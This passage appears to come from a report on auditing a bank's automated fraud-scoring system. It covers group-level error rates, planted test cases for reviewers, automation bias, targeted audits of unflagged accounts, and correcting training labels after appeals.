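An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 80 of the 400 audited customers had recently moved to the country, and the bank had wrongly restricted 20 of them (25%), compared with 40 of the other 320 (12.5%). The margins of error are about 9.5 and 3.6 percentage points, so the gap is probably real, but a sample a quarter of the size could not have shown it reliably. According to Mondaq, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to check for bias every month. A bank could do the same, combining several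 months of results for small groups.

### Test cases and accounts left alone

A bank can measure its reviewers more directly by planting old, anonymised cases with known answers in their queue. Some should involve honest customers with high risk scores, and others criminals with low ones. If reviewers wrongly restrict 10 of 50 honest customers in the test, their error rate on such cases is about 20%, plus or minus 11 points. Test cases can also give reviewers practice with rare events, which automation leaves people least prepared to handle, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They are less useful for testing how well reviewers question customers, unless someone plays the customer.

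Because reviewers record a decision before seeing the score, the bank can count how often they abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong score. Rosbach and colleagues describe this measure as a way to separate automation bias from other mistakes.

Reviewers' habits may change over months of work. Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which people start and stop receiving an algorithm's advice at different, randomly chosen times. A bank that did this with its fraud score could learn whether experienced reviewers rely on it more than new ones do, and whether they can still judge a case without it.

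Audits should include accounts that the bank left alone. A random search finds very little misuse, so the bank should concentrate on accounts just below the threshold and those its reviewers have cleared. Suppose 40 of the 100 misused accounts that the software missed are among the 5,000 with scores just below the threshold. Auditors would find about one misused account for every 125 they checked in that group, compared with one in 9,900 in a random search. They should still sample some low-scoring accounts, because a customer under pressure from a partner may have a score near zero. If auditors check some kinds of account more often than others, the bank has to weight the results to correct for this before estimating an overall rate.

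### Teaching the model from reversals

When a reviewer clears a customer, the bank should correct the label in the data it uses to train its model. It should record separately whether the suspicion was wrong and whether the restriction was too severe. If staff reopen an account only because closure would cause great hardship, the bank should not relabel the customer's payments as legitimate.

Unreviewed closures are a greater danger. Suppose 1,000 customers show the same pattern as Helen Marsh, and 300 of them are criminals. The bank closes all 1,000 accounts, and 50 honest customers win appeals. If the bank then labels the other 950 as criminals, its next model will learn that the pattern means fraud 95% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The new scores may be high enough for the software to act without a review, so fewer people will be able to notice the mistake.

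The bank should treat an unreviewed closure as unknown and estimate the true rate from random audits. It should also wait before labelling an open account honest, because a victim may take months to report a fraud. Before the bank uses a corrected model, it should test the model on audited cases that were not used in training, including cases where a criminal claimed to have sold a van.

Correcting the model helps future customers but does not reopen accounts the bank has already closed. If successful appeals show that the software misreads vehicle sales, the bank should find everyone it restricted for the same reason and review their cases without waiting for complaints.
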